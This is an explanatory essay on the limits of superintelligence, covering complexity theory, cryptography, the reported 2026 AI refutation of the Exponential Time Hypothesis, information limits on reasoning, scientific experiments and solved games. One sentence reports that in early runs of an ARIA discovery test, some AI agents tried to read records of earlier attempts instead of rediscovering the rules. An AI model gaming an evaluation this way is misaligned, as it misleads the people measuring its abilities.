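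The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, points out that if P and NP differ, this limits human brains as well as computers, so it gives no information about how brains and computers differ. To defeat humanity, Aaronson says, machines wouldn't have to solve every problem in NP quickly. They would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that people got from evolution. A *heuristic* is a method that usually works but isn't guaranteed to.

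Complexity theory can show it is very likely that no reasoner will ever solve certain problems perfectly. Headroom depends on how far the best human heuristics fall short of the best that any reasoner could use, and no theorem measures that gap. For the world tour, the gap is at most 0.0474%. For a hard scheduling problem that has no known good lower bound, it could be large. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, once reassured mathematicians that hard problems would keep them in work. In the same passage he mentioned programs that play chess and Go at superhuman levels, and as Gwern says, those games are computationally hard too.

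### Problems chosen to be hard

Cryptography is different because its designers choose problems that heuristics don't help solve. Computers generate secret keys at random, so nearly every case has to be hard, not just a few.

For example, many websites prove their identity with a 617-digit number that is the product of two prime numbers of about 309 digits each. A laptop can multiply the primes in far less than a second, but anyone who wants to impersonate the website has to find them from the product. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number, using about as much computing as one processor core would do in 2,700 years. With the best published methods for ordinary computers, factoring a 617-digit number would take more than a billion times as much computing.

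Other ciphers use a secret key of 256 random bits, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A supercomputer testing 10¹⁸ keys a second would take about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all. Adding one more bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the user. If the cipher has no weakness, a much cleverer attacker has hardly any advantage over an ordinary one.

Nobody has proved that any of these ciphers is secure. Even a proof that P and NP differ wouldn't be enough, since it would show only that some cases are hard. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, and engineers are already replacing the codes that depend on factoring. So a problem's difficulty can depend on the kinds of machines available as well as the methods known.

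Attackers also look for ways around the mathematics. Gwern lists methods that documents leaked by Edward Snowden attribute to the NSA, the American electronic spy agency, such as adding hardware to computers intercepted in the post, stealing keys and putting secret weaknesses into security software. He concludes that the exact difficulty of factoring is often one of the least important influences on a system's security. A superintelligence might therefore be very good at reading other people's messages even if it were no better than anyone else at factoring a 617-digit number.

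### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best algorithms for 3-SAT had cut the number of steps from 2ⁿ to 1.307ⁿ, and it was natural to ask whether the base could keep falling towards 1. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, one of the inventors of ResolveSat, proposed that it couldn't. Their *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, or ETH, says that there is some constant ε greater than zero such that no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about

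2^(εn) steps.

Trying every assignment of n variables takes about 2^n steps, while the better algorithm takes about 2^(0.386n). If the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is true, other algorithms may reduce the 0.386 further, but only down to some limit above zero.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI had posted its manuscript nine days earlier. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described such manuscripts as "raw research data" that outside experts would have to turn into understanding. According to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, a Polish news report, Anthropic made its announcement a few hours after OpenAI and said its model had reached a nearly identical proof on 16 October, the same day as OpenAI's model.

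The running time that both companies claim appears in Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The algorithms solve 3-SAT, and even count the solutions, in

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n)) steps,

where C is a constant. As n grows, √(log n) outgrows log log n, so the exponent per variable shrinks towards zero. This is exactly what ETH forbids.

But the exponent shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were natural, it would be 0.71 per variable for a million variables, much worse than the earlier 0.386. Under the same assumptions, the new method would become faster only at about 10⁷⁹ variables, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

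The real constants make things far worse. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) estimated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm starts to beat the best earlier ones. When there are as many clauses as variables, the published version needs about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to beat them. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to 2⁴²⁰, or about 10¹²⁶. The 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe would be too few even to read a problem of that size. For 3-SAT problems in general, even the improved version needs a number of variables that is 2.6 billion digits long.

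These figures come from a single-author preprint written with Anthropic's Claude models, and they count only the main part of the running time. They are consistent with another group's findings on OpenAI's work. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's proofs guarantees no improvement on trying every assignment until the variables and clauses together number more than 2 to the power of a billion. Majdoddin also argues that adjusting the constants won't make Anthropic's approach practical. Algorithms built in the same general way can't gain anything on 3-SAT as a whole below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a new idea.

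### How far the proofs have been checked

Both companies published versions of their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, as NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported. According to the Czech site Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower running time than its paper claims, but one that is still fast enough to refute the hypothesis.

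A Lean proof leaves much less room for a hidden mistake. People still have to confirm that Lean checked the right statement, with the right definitions of an algorithm and a running time. Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. GeekWeek reports that the reviewers plan to write a human-readable version of the proof and to hold an online conference before the end of 2026.

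In November 2026, *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* still described OpenAI's claim as under independent review. Brunner and colleagues already treat the hypothesis as false. Two machine-checked proofs are strong evidence that they are right, but it makes sense to wait for the review before calling it settled.

Even if both proofs are correct, nobody has shown that P equals NP. Showing that would take an algorithm whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. For a million variables, an algorithm whose running time grew as the cube of n would need 10¹⁸ steps, which a leading supercomputer could do in about a second. If C is again taken to be 1, the number of steps the claimed algorithms would need is about 2 to the power of 706,000.

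### What a disproof would change

In theory, a faster method for 3-SAT also speeds up other problems. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several whose solving time would no longer grow exponentially. One is Independent Set, which amounts to choosing as many guests as possible from a list so that no two dislike each other. The benefit doesn't extend to every hard problem. If the solution must form a connected network, the natural translation into 3-SAT uses about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n cancels the gain.

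Hundreds of papers had used ETH to show that other problems have no fast algorithm, and a *WIRED* headline said that AI had made decades of research "irrelevant". Brunner and colleagues show that most of these results survive with a small change. They replace ETH with the *Satisfiability Hypothesis*, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT it comes to the claim that no algorithm takes only

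2^(n^(1−ε)) steps

for any fixed ε greater than zero. It would rule out 2^(n^0.9) steps, for example. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because they reduce the exponent by less than any fixed power of n. A problem that needed about 2^√n steps under ETH still needs nearly that many under the older hypothesis.

A confirmed disproof wouldn't make any problem of practical size easier to solve. The dinner with 5,000 guests would be as far out of reach as before, and premise 3 would still fail for it. The news agency AFP interviewed the three reviewers for *Shock, vindication, regret* (The Standard, 2026). Impagliazzo expected almost no one to see immediate consequences. He said the result is not a security threat at present, but that future extensions might require stronger encryption, since a first breakthrough usually leads to improvements. Williams called the result theoretical, but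 said it opens up the possibility of much more efficient computing in a wide range of situations.

It would, however, weaken arguments that treat the difficulty of a problem as fixed. Naam and Walsh reason from how fast the work grows, which for most problems of this kind means how fast it grows with the best known method. If ETH is false, many experts were wrong about what better methods could achieve, and AI systems found the mistake. That would be a gain from intelligence that no amount of hardware could have replaced. However, according to GeekWeek, OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing its model used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from large-scale search.

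Much larger gains remain possible because part of the theory is unproven. If somebody found an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps, a supercomputer could handle about 7,000 variables in a year, compared with 220 today, and could easily solve the problem with 5,000 guests. According to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no such algorithm exists. P and NP could differ even if this hypothesis were false, and nobody has proved either the hypothesis or the conjecture that P and NP differ.

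## Facts and physics that reasoning alone cannot supply

In the dinner puzzle, the host had every relevant fact and lacked only computing time. For most practical questions, we lack facts as well. The laws of physics specify how one state of the world changes into the next, but not which state the world is in. Newton's laws are the same in every solar system, so nobody can work out from them alone how many planets ours has. Medicine depends on far more facts of this kind. Carroll's equation for everyday physics is a few lines long, whereas the human genome has about three billion letters from an alphabet of four, or up to six billion bits. Much of that sequence resulted from evolutionary accidents, and the same laws would have allowed countless others.

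### What thinking can't add to evidence

Information theory has a precise way of measuring how much a piece of evidence reveals. Let X be the fact someone wants to know. If its possible values have probabilities p(x), the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) · log₂ p(x).

Let Y be the evidence, and H(X | Y) the uncertainty that remains, on average, after seeing it. The evidence then supplies

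I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) bits.

Now suppose a reasoner studies Y and reaches a conclusion Z, with no other source of information about X. Mathematicians write this as X → Y → Z, and the *data-processing inequality* is the theorem that in every such case

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

In words, no amount of processing can get more information about a fact out of the evidence than the evidence contains. The proof counts the information in Y and Z together in two ways:

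I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y).

The last term is zero because Z adds no information about X once Y is known. The second term can't be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; Y).

If it rains on 40% of days, the umbrella owner's uncertainty about whether it will rain tomorrow is 0.97 bits. Checking the barometer reduces this to an average of 0.59 bits, so the reading supplies 0.38 bits of information about tomorrow's rain. A superintelligence that thought about the reading for a century would still get only 0.38 bits from it.

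This limit applies to every reasoner, but it is less restrictive than it seems. For someone who also has forty years of local weather records, the limit is whatever the barometer and the records contain together. The inequality also doesn't account for how hard it is to extract information. A website's 617-digit number contains all the information about its two prime factors, since only one pair fits, yet nobody can extract it. One reasoner can therefore get much closer to the limit than another with the same evidence.

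### A falling apple on a webcam

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thinks human scientists are extremely far from the limit of what can be deduced from data. His story *That Alien Message* (2008) takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that spells out binary digits. The message stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 digits. Years of work leave two theories, that the digits are a picture of a world with five dimensions of space or that they encode a cellular automaton, like Rule 110. Ten years later a second message begins, and its first 128 digits fit the five-dimensional theory but none of the leading automata. The senders turn out to be rather unintelligent aliens whose computer is running our universe. Humanity learns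 their physics, tricks them and breaks out into their world. This takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the aliens.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned only a minute fraction of what his observations could have taught him. He claims that an ideal reasoner watching an apple fall through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

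He accepts that there is a limit. One more bit, he writes, can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he objects when people assume that a bound must be a reasonable size by human standards. This is a good objection, and it applies equally to premise 5 of the finite-laws argument.

The apple example is harder to defend. In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal replied that three frames aren't enough to identify Newton's law of gravity, let alone Einstein's. Under Newton's law, two 100-gram apples at rest half a metre apart in empty space attract each other, but each moves only about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is more than ten times smaller because of an arithmetic error, but a webcam couldn't detect either movement.) A gentle breeze pushes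 on an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls. A video of two apples falling side by side therefore looks like evidence against attraction between masses.

The video shows that apples accelerate downwards, but many theories predict that. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert a constant force on everything. Newton's explanation requires an invisible object about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple, millions of times further away than anything in the picture. Even a reasoner who guessed this would not know how the force depends on distance. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million if it follows Newton's inverse-square law, and by nearly five if it follows an inverse-cube law. A webcam picture about a thousand pixels high can't show the difference.

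titotal also included two pictures for readers to study, one of an apple and one of grass, and revealed at the end that both came from computer animations. Neither law of gravity was in the relevant code, so anyone who had deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

Part of the disagreement is about what Yudkowsky meant. titotal takes him to mean that the reasoner would consider general relativity fairly likely, and the reply refutes that version. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the reasoner would merely think of the theory. Einstein started from the observation that someone in a closed room can't distinguish gravity from steady acceleration, the same ambiguity titotal finds in the video. But thinking of a theory isn't much use without a way to tell whether it is right. In Yudkowsky's own story, a planet full of brilliant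 people spent ten years on the first message and still needed the second to choose between their theories.

His broader point about wasted evidence has some support from history. Gorelik (2023), in *Could Galileo Discover the Law of Universal Gravitation in 1611*, describes a route to Newton's law that needed only Galileo's knowledge and skills. Newton published the law in 1687, so on this account the evidence had been sufficient for about 75 years. Such routes look easier in hindsight. Still, titotal agrees that an AI with the same information as human physicists could have found the laws much faster, and argues only that it would have needed the experiments.

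### If the laws fit on a postcard

A 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, raised the same issue about science as a whole. The opening post argued that Amodei doubts a vastly superhuman mind could get around what look like fundamental bottlenecks. A commenter quoted him telling the journalist Ross Douthat that with some problems in biology, "you just have to try things".

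Another commenter asked what it could mean, in principle, to need an experiment if the laws of physics fit on a postcard. The commenter argued that people need experiments to find the laws, but after that experiments only save computing. Someone replied that people also need experiments to learn contingent facts, such as how biology works. Someone else pointed out that the laws don't provide a starting point, so a mind that could derive biology from physics would still have to find out what a dog is.

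The replies are right, even if computing is unlimited. A computer that simulated every world the laws allow would simulate ours, but only observation could show which one we live in. The postcard argument is better as a warning against assuming that every experiment is essential. Chemists run many experiments to learn things that follow from Schrödinger's equation and a list of ingredients they already have. With enough computing or better approximations, they could skip these experiments.

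In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei lists five things that limit progress besides intelligence:

| Limiting factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the last |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three bodies under gravity much further ahead than today's computers can |
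| Constraints from humans | Clinical trials have legal requirements, and people are slow to change their habits |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy |

He uses the list to reject two extreme views: that superhuman AI would transform the world in days, and that missing data and social obstacles would leave it with almost nothing to add. He expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less later, as it finds ways around them. For example, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or build the larger accelerator that the physicists need.

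A commenter in the thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* thought Amodei still conceded too much, and asked how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks have no way round them. The question is reasonable for regulations and slow instruments. It is a weaker objection to the need for data because, by the data-processing inequality, no reasoning can recover a missing fact from evidence that contains no trace of it. A clever reasoner can at best find another source of evidence that is cheaper or quicker to use.

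### Some experiments, or as many as now?

The need for experiments does not by itself show that science can't go much faster, because its speed also depends on how many experiments are needed. Suppose that one of 1,024 blood samples contains a virus. A laboratory that tests them one at a time needs about 500 tests on average. If it instead mixes drops from half of the samples and tests the mixture, it learns which half contains the infected one. Repeating this on the remaining samples finds it in ten tests, about fifty times fewer. No method can guarantee success with fewer than ten, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish at most 512 cases.

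Savings like this are harder to get when results are noisy. If a drug raises the proportion of patients who recover from 50% to 55%, a trial needs roughly 1,560 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cleverer analysis of the same yes-or-no outcomes can't reduce that number much. The trial might need fewer patients if it enrolled those likely to respond or measured something more informative than recovery, but patients would still take as long to recover.

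Nobody knows how far above the minimum most sciences are. Amodei, a former biologist who now sells AI, gives one reason to think that parts of biology are well above it. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a tool or technique like this, drives more than half of the progress in biology. His informed guess is that if there were many more talented researchers, they could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

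The clearest measurements are for narrow tasks. To find an antibody that attaches to a given target, companies usually immunise animals or screen millions or billions of candidates. In 2025 the company Chai Discovery reported testing antibodies designed by its AI model Chai-2 against 52 targets, with no more than 20 designs per target. For half the targets, at least one design attached. These are the company's own results, and attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine. The model had also learned from decades of other people's laboratory work, so it was partly reusing old experiments. That reuse is still useful, because the next project doesn't have to repeat them.

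Researchers are building tests of whether AI can make scientific discoveries. The British research agency ARIA (2026) asks AI agents to work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents tried to read the records of previous attempts instead of rediscovering the rules. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. If a system did so using only the evidence available at the time, that would suggest that scientists had lacked the idea rather than the data. Success on either test would not show how many of the experiments in a modern laboratory are unnecessary.

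### The sixth place of decimals

Some of the missing information is about the laws themselves. At the opening of a Chicago laboratory in 1894, the American physicist Albert Michelson said that physicists had probably established most of the great underlying principles. He quoted an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that the future truths of physics would be found in the sixth place of decimals. People often cite this as a mistake, although Michelson also said that it was never safe to rule out new marvels. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year, and Henri Becquerel discovered radioactivity the year after that. Neither discovery required measurements to six decimal places, and Becquerel made his by examining a fogged photographic plate.

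But small discrepancies can matter a great deal, and Michelson had already found one of the most important. Physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the ether. The Earth orbits the Sun at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so its motion through the ether should have made light's travel times along two perpendicular paths differ by roughly one part in 100 million. In 1887 Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference with an instrument on a stone slab floating in mercury, and found none. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts how Hendrik Lorentz defended the ether theory by proposing that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide the effect. Einstein explained the result in 1905 without the ether.

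Physicists could not use the experiment to choose between the two accounts, because both predicted the same null result. They had a crucial measurement for 18 years before they had the best explanation of it. A more capable reasoner might well have found that explanation sooner, without new data.

Mercury's orbit shows how ambiguous a discrepancy can be. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly around the Sun. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that the pull of the other planets explained most of this motion but left about 38 arcseconds a century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Later astronomers corrected the figure to 43. Mercury orbits the Sun 415 times in a century, so the error in Newton's theory was about one part in 12 million.

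Le Verrier suspected an undiscovered planet near the Sun, and he had good reason to. Years earlier he had used irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to predict where astronomers would find Neptune. This time they searched for decades and found no planet. In 1894, the year of Michelson's speech, Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That fitted Mercury, but it later turned out not to fit the Moon. Einstein finally explained the discrepancy in 1915. In general relativity, the extra movement in each orbit is

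6πGM / (c² a(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the average of Mercury's greatest and least distances from the Sun, and e a measure of how stretched its orbit is. Over 415 orbits this comes to 43 arcseconds, and Einstein had not adjusted any number in the formula to make it fit. The theory also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919.

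Einstein developed general relativity mainly by reasoning about how to make gravity consistent with his earlier work, and he used Mercury's orbit as a check. But uranium, X-rays and Mercury's orbit all had to be observed before anyone could explain them, and a previously unseen planet would have been a good explanation for the orbit if astronomers had found one.

### More digits without a new law

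The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is a recent case where extra digits have not led to a clear discovery. A muon behaves like a tiny magnet whose strength depends on a number called g. In the simplest quantum theory, g is exactly 2, but short-lived particles that appear and disappear around the muon raise g slightly. Unknown particles would also affect g, so physicists compare the measured value of (g − 2)/2 with the value the known laws predict. Hertzog and Hoferichter (2025), in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon*, explain that the effect of a heavy new particle typically grows with the square of the mass of the particle being measured, which makes the muon about 43,000 times as sensitive to such particles as the electron is.

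The experimenters keep muons circling in a magnetic ring. If g were exactly 2, each muon's magnetic axis would turn at the same rate as its direction of travel. Because g is slightly larger, the axis gets ahead at a rate proportional to g − 2. When a muon decays, it emits a positron. The most energetic positrons tend to fly off along the muon's axis, so the number that detectors count rises and falls as the axis turns. Measuring g − 2 directly gains nearly three digits over measuring g and subtracting 2, much as LIGO gains precision by measuring only the difference between its arms.

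In the early 2000s an experiment at Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, found a value about three standard deviations above the prediction. Such a gap is large enough to interest physicists but too small to count as a discovery. The Fermilab laboratory near Chicago repeated the experiment with more than a trillion muons and announced its final result in June 2025. According to CERN Courier, its precision of 127 parts per billion was four times better than Brookhaven's. The measurements agreed with each other, and meanwhile the theorists changed their prediction:

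| | (g − 2)/2, in units of 10⁻¹¹ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, 2020 | 116,591,810 | 43 |
| Prediction, 2025 | 116,592,033 | 62 |
| Measurement, average of all experiments | 116,592,071.5 | 14.5 |

The measured magnetic moment of the muon is 5.8 standard deviations above the 2020 prediction, which would normally be enough to claim a discovery, but only 0.6 above the 2025 prediction. The two predictions differ mostly in their estimates of the effect of the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together and is very hard to calculate with. In 2020 theorists worked out this effect from measurements of colliding electrons and positrons. A later set of measurements disagreed with the earlier ones, so in 2025 they relied on large computer simulations of the force. Keshavarzi writes in *Muon g-2 achieves record precision but theoretical tensions remain* that the conflict between predictions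 has put any discovery of new physics on hold.

Hertzog and Hoferichter estimate that the prediction must become four times more precise to make full use of the measurement. Physicists already know the laws needed for that calculation, so a more capable reasoner might settle the matter without measuring more muons. That would be a gain from greater intelligence even if the known laws turned out to be correct.

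### Quantum gravity and the Planck energy

Physicists also know of a gap in their laws that no existing experiment has measured. They have no agreed quantum theory of gravity that works when gravity is extremely strong, as at the centre of a black hole. Such effects should become large at around the Planck energy,

√(ħc⁵ / G) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts.

CERN's Large Hadron Collider, the most powerful collider ever built, collides protons at 1.36 × 10¹³ electronvolts, about 900 trillion times less than the Planck energy. Its ring is 27 km around. A ring that reached the Planck energy with magnets of the same strength would be about 2,500 light years around, even if the particles lost no energy on the way. The most energetic cosmic ray on record carried about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts, about 40 million times less than the Planck energy.

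More precise measurements can't easily make up for a collider's limited energy. In the simplest theories, the effects of quantum gravity are proportional to the square of the energy, so at the collider they would change results by about one part in 10³⁰. The best atomic clocks measure to one part in 10¹⁹, and LIGO to one part in 10²².

Amodei cites particle physics as a field where extra intelligence might hardly help, except by getting a larger accelerator built sooner. Reasoning can rule out some theories. A quantum theory of gravity, for example, must be self-consistent and agree with general relativity and quantum mechanics wherever physicists have tested them. If only one theory met those conditions, a superintelligence could find it by reasoning alone, but nobody knows whether only one does. If more than one did, the superintelligence would need an observation to choose between them.

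That observation might not need a galactic collider. In 2009 NASA's Fermi telescope detected a burst of gamma rays that had been travelling for about seven billion years. Rays of very different energies arrived within a second or so of each other, which counted against theories in which quantum gravity makes light's speed depend on its energy. Over that distance, a difference in speed too small for any laboratory to detect would have produced a measurable delay. Physicists have also proposed testing whether gravity is quantum by placing two tiny objects side by side and checking whether their gravity links their quantum states. A superintelligence might be much better than people at inventing experiments like these, and this seems a more likely route to quantum gravity than pure deduction.

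The limit on what a superintelligence could do at some task may be higher or lower than today's laws suggest, because undiscovered physics could make new things possible or rule out things that now look possible. Relativity, for example, made nuclear energy understandable, but it also ruled out sending signals faster than light, which Newton's physics had allowed. Quantum mechanics led to lasers and transistors, but it also rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state.

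If Carroll is right about everyday physics, most of these surprises would need conditions that nobody can easily create, so they would have little effect on medicine or engineering. *From AGI to ASI* points out that even continued progress far beyond the human level wouldn't guarantee that AI could cure ageing or rearrange matter at will. The fact that physics is unfinished gives no more reason to expect a superintelligence to travel faster than light than to expect it to run into a new limit on computing.

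## Tasks with a point of enough, and tasks without one

According to Premise 4, once a reasoner has all the facts and computing power a task requires, intelligence beyond the level the task needs gains nothing. People have proved that this is exactly true for a few games and puzzles.

### Games and puzzles that people have solved

Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 possible positions, so a laptop can quickly check every line of play and confirm that two players who make no mistakes always draw. Neither player could get a better result against the other by becoming more intelligent.

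The Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba and two colleagues proved that any of them can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, counting a half turn as one. They split the positions into about 2.2 billion families, used symmetry and overlaps to reduce these to 56 million, and had computers at Google find a solution of at most 20 turns for every position in each family. The search would have taken one ordinary computer about 35 years. Michael Reid had already shown in 1995 that at least one position needs all 20 turns, so even a superintelligence could not solve that position in fewer.

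Draughts, or checkers, has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that neither player can force a win. One program worked backwards from the end of the game. It evaluated every position with one piece left, used those results to evaluate every position with two, and continued up to ten pieces, producing a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forwards from the start for lines of play that led into the database.

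The forward search could skip nearly all positions because, to prove that Black can avoid losing, a program has to consider every move White might make but only one good reply to each. If each player has b moves to choose from and the game lasts d moves in total, this reduces the number of lines of play from bᵈ to about b^(d/2) at best. The search took roughly 10¹⁴ steps, about one for every five million positions in the game.

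The result is a draughts program that nobody can beat. Marion Tinsley, the strongest human player, had already come close to that standard, losing only three games between 1950 and 1991. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy (2017) uses draughts as an example of a problem that allows no further improvement once it is completely solved.

But Schaeffer and colleagues solved draughts only in a limited sense. Their proof shows how to play from the start of the game without losing, but not necessarily how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake. So there is still something to gain against players who make mistakes.

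In noughts and crosses, for example, every opening move leads to a draw with best play, whether it is in the centre, in a corner or on an edge. But four of the eight possible replies to a centre opening lose, and seven of the eight replies to a corner opening do. Two players who never lose can therefore get very different results against a beginner, depending on how they open. Gévay and Danner (2014), in *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris*, found that many drawn positions in that game also leave one player a single small mistake away from losing. In these games, the goal of never losing has an exact point of enough, but the goal of winning as often as possible has a higher one that depends on the opponent's habits.

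Othello may be the largest game solved so far. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, claimed that it too is a draw. Takizawa listed 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves and chose 2,587 whose values would settle the game. Those values depended on the values of 1.5 billion later positions, each with 36 empty squares. A modified version of the Othello program Edax computed the later values by examining about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

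When the claim appeared, Computational Complexity (2023) warned that nobody had refereed or independently verified it. A Japanese computing magazine repeated the warning in March 2024, in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, examined the change to his program and approved it in the forum thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), but he didn't repeat the calculation. Takizawa published the code and the results, so others can repeat it. The claim is probably right, but it has weaker support than the draughts proof, parts of which other researchers have checked.

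Takizawa's program, like the one for draughts, may fail to exploit an opponent's blunder. *Semi-Strongly solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a better kind of solution, in which the program always takes a win if the opponent's mistakes allow one, but provides it only for Othello on a smaller, six-by-six board.

### Chess, where the best engines mostly draw

Chess is finite too, but Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that it has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions and expected it to stay unsolved for a long time. Programmers have solved every ending with seven pieces or fewer, while a game starts with 32.

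Without a solution, the best measure of chess players is their Elo rating, which predicts results from the difference between two players. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014, and in recent years he has been at around 2,840. The strongest program, Stockfish, has a rating of roughly 3,650 on CCRL, a list based on games between computers. The two scales don't match exactly, but a gap of 800 points would mean that Carlsen scored about one point in a hundred games.

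Most chess games between equally strong engines are draws. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind had the program AlphaZero play thousands of games against itself. About 88% were draws with one second per move, and about 98% with one minute per move, so sixty times as much computing changed the result of roughly one game in ten. Draughts programmers had seen something similar years before. Their experiments showed diminishing returns from searching beyond a certain depth, according to ChessBase's *500 billion billion moves later, computers solve checkers*.

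Engine tournaments now often start games from openings that favour one side, because otherwise too few games would have a winner. The engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed. Better programs still do better from these positions. Stockfish's developers reported that their 2024 version was up to 46 Elo points stronger than the 2023 one.

If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts expect, the best engines may be close to the highest possible rating. A perfect player who beat Stockfish twice in a hundred games and drew the rest would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating only seven points higher. Draws between copies of the same engine don't prove that it is this good, since both sides have the same blind spots.

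Humans can be far below the ceiling even so. Suppose a player has a fixed chance of making a losing mistake on each move, and the opponent never fails to punish one:

| Chance of a losing mistake on each move | Chance of making none in 50 moves |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8% |
| 1% | 61% |
| 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 99.5% |

Someone who finds a safe move 99% of the time loses about four games in ten. Making a tenth as many mistakes saves most of those games, but a further tenfold improvement saves only four or five more in every hundred played. So one engine can make a tenth as many mistakes as another and still usually draw with it, while both beat every human. Real mistakes cluster in difficult positions, which makes these figures less exact but doesn't change the pattern.

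A strong player can also make an opponent's mistakes more likely. A version of the chess engine Leela, trained to start without one of its knights, has beaten grandmasters in fast games. It would almost certainly lose to a perfect opponent without that knight, so it has to steer toward positions where people are likely to make mistakes.

### When an opponent sets the level

In a contest, how much intelligence someone needs depends on their opponent, and a moderate advantage in one game can grow over a match. Using ratings from 2016, Gwern calculates in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the engine Komodo would have won 94% of games against Carlsen at his peak and 99.8% of five-game matches. His calculation treats the expected score as the chance of winning, which ignores draws. Premise 4 fails in contests like this until one side can't improve its chances.

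In some contests, a player can become good enough to be safe against any opponent. Someone who chooses each move in rock-paper-scissors by rolling a die will break even on average against anyone, including a superintelligence. The draughts program is just as safe, however intelligent its opponent is.

Luck also helps weaker players win, but mainly in short contests. A player with a 51% chance of winning each round has almost no edge in a single round, but wins the majority of 10,000 rounds about 98% of the time. Extra resources can help a weaker player more than luck does. A grandmaster with plenty of time should beat any engine that starts without its queen, however well it plays.

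Gains over competitors can also cancel out. If two investment firms buy the same improved forecasting system, neither gets ahead, but a firm that refused to buy it would fall behind. Extra intelligence can therefore be worth a lot to each competitor even when it benefits the group very little.

### The same result, sooner or for less

The hardest Rubik's Cube positions need 20 turns, and no one can reduce that number, but the turns can be made faster. The best human solvers take about three seconds, and in 2025 a robot built by students at Purdue University took 0.103 seconds. In draughts, Schaeffer's team spent from 1989 to 1996 calculating the endings with up to eight pieces, and in 2001 the same calculation took a month.

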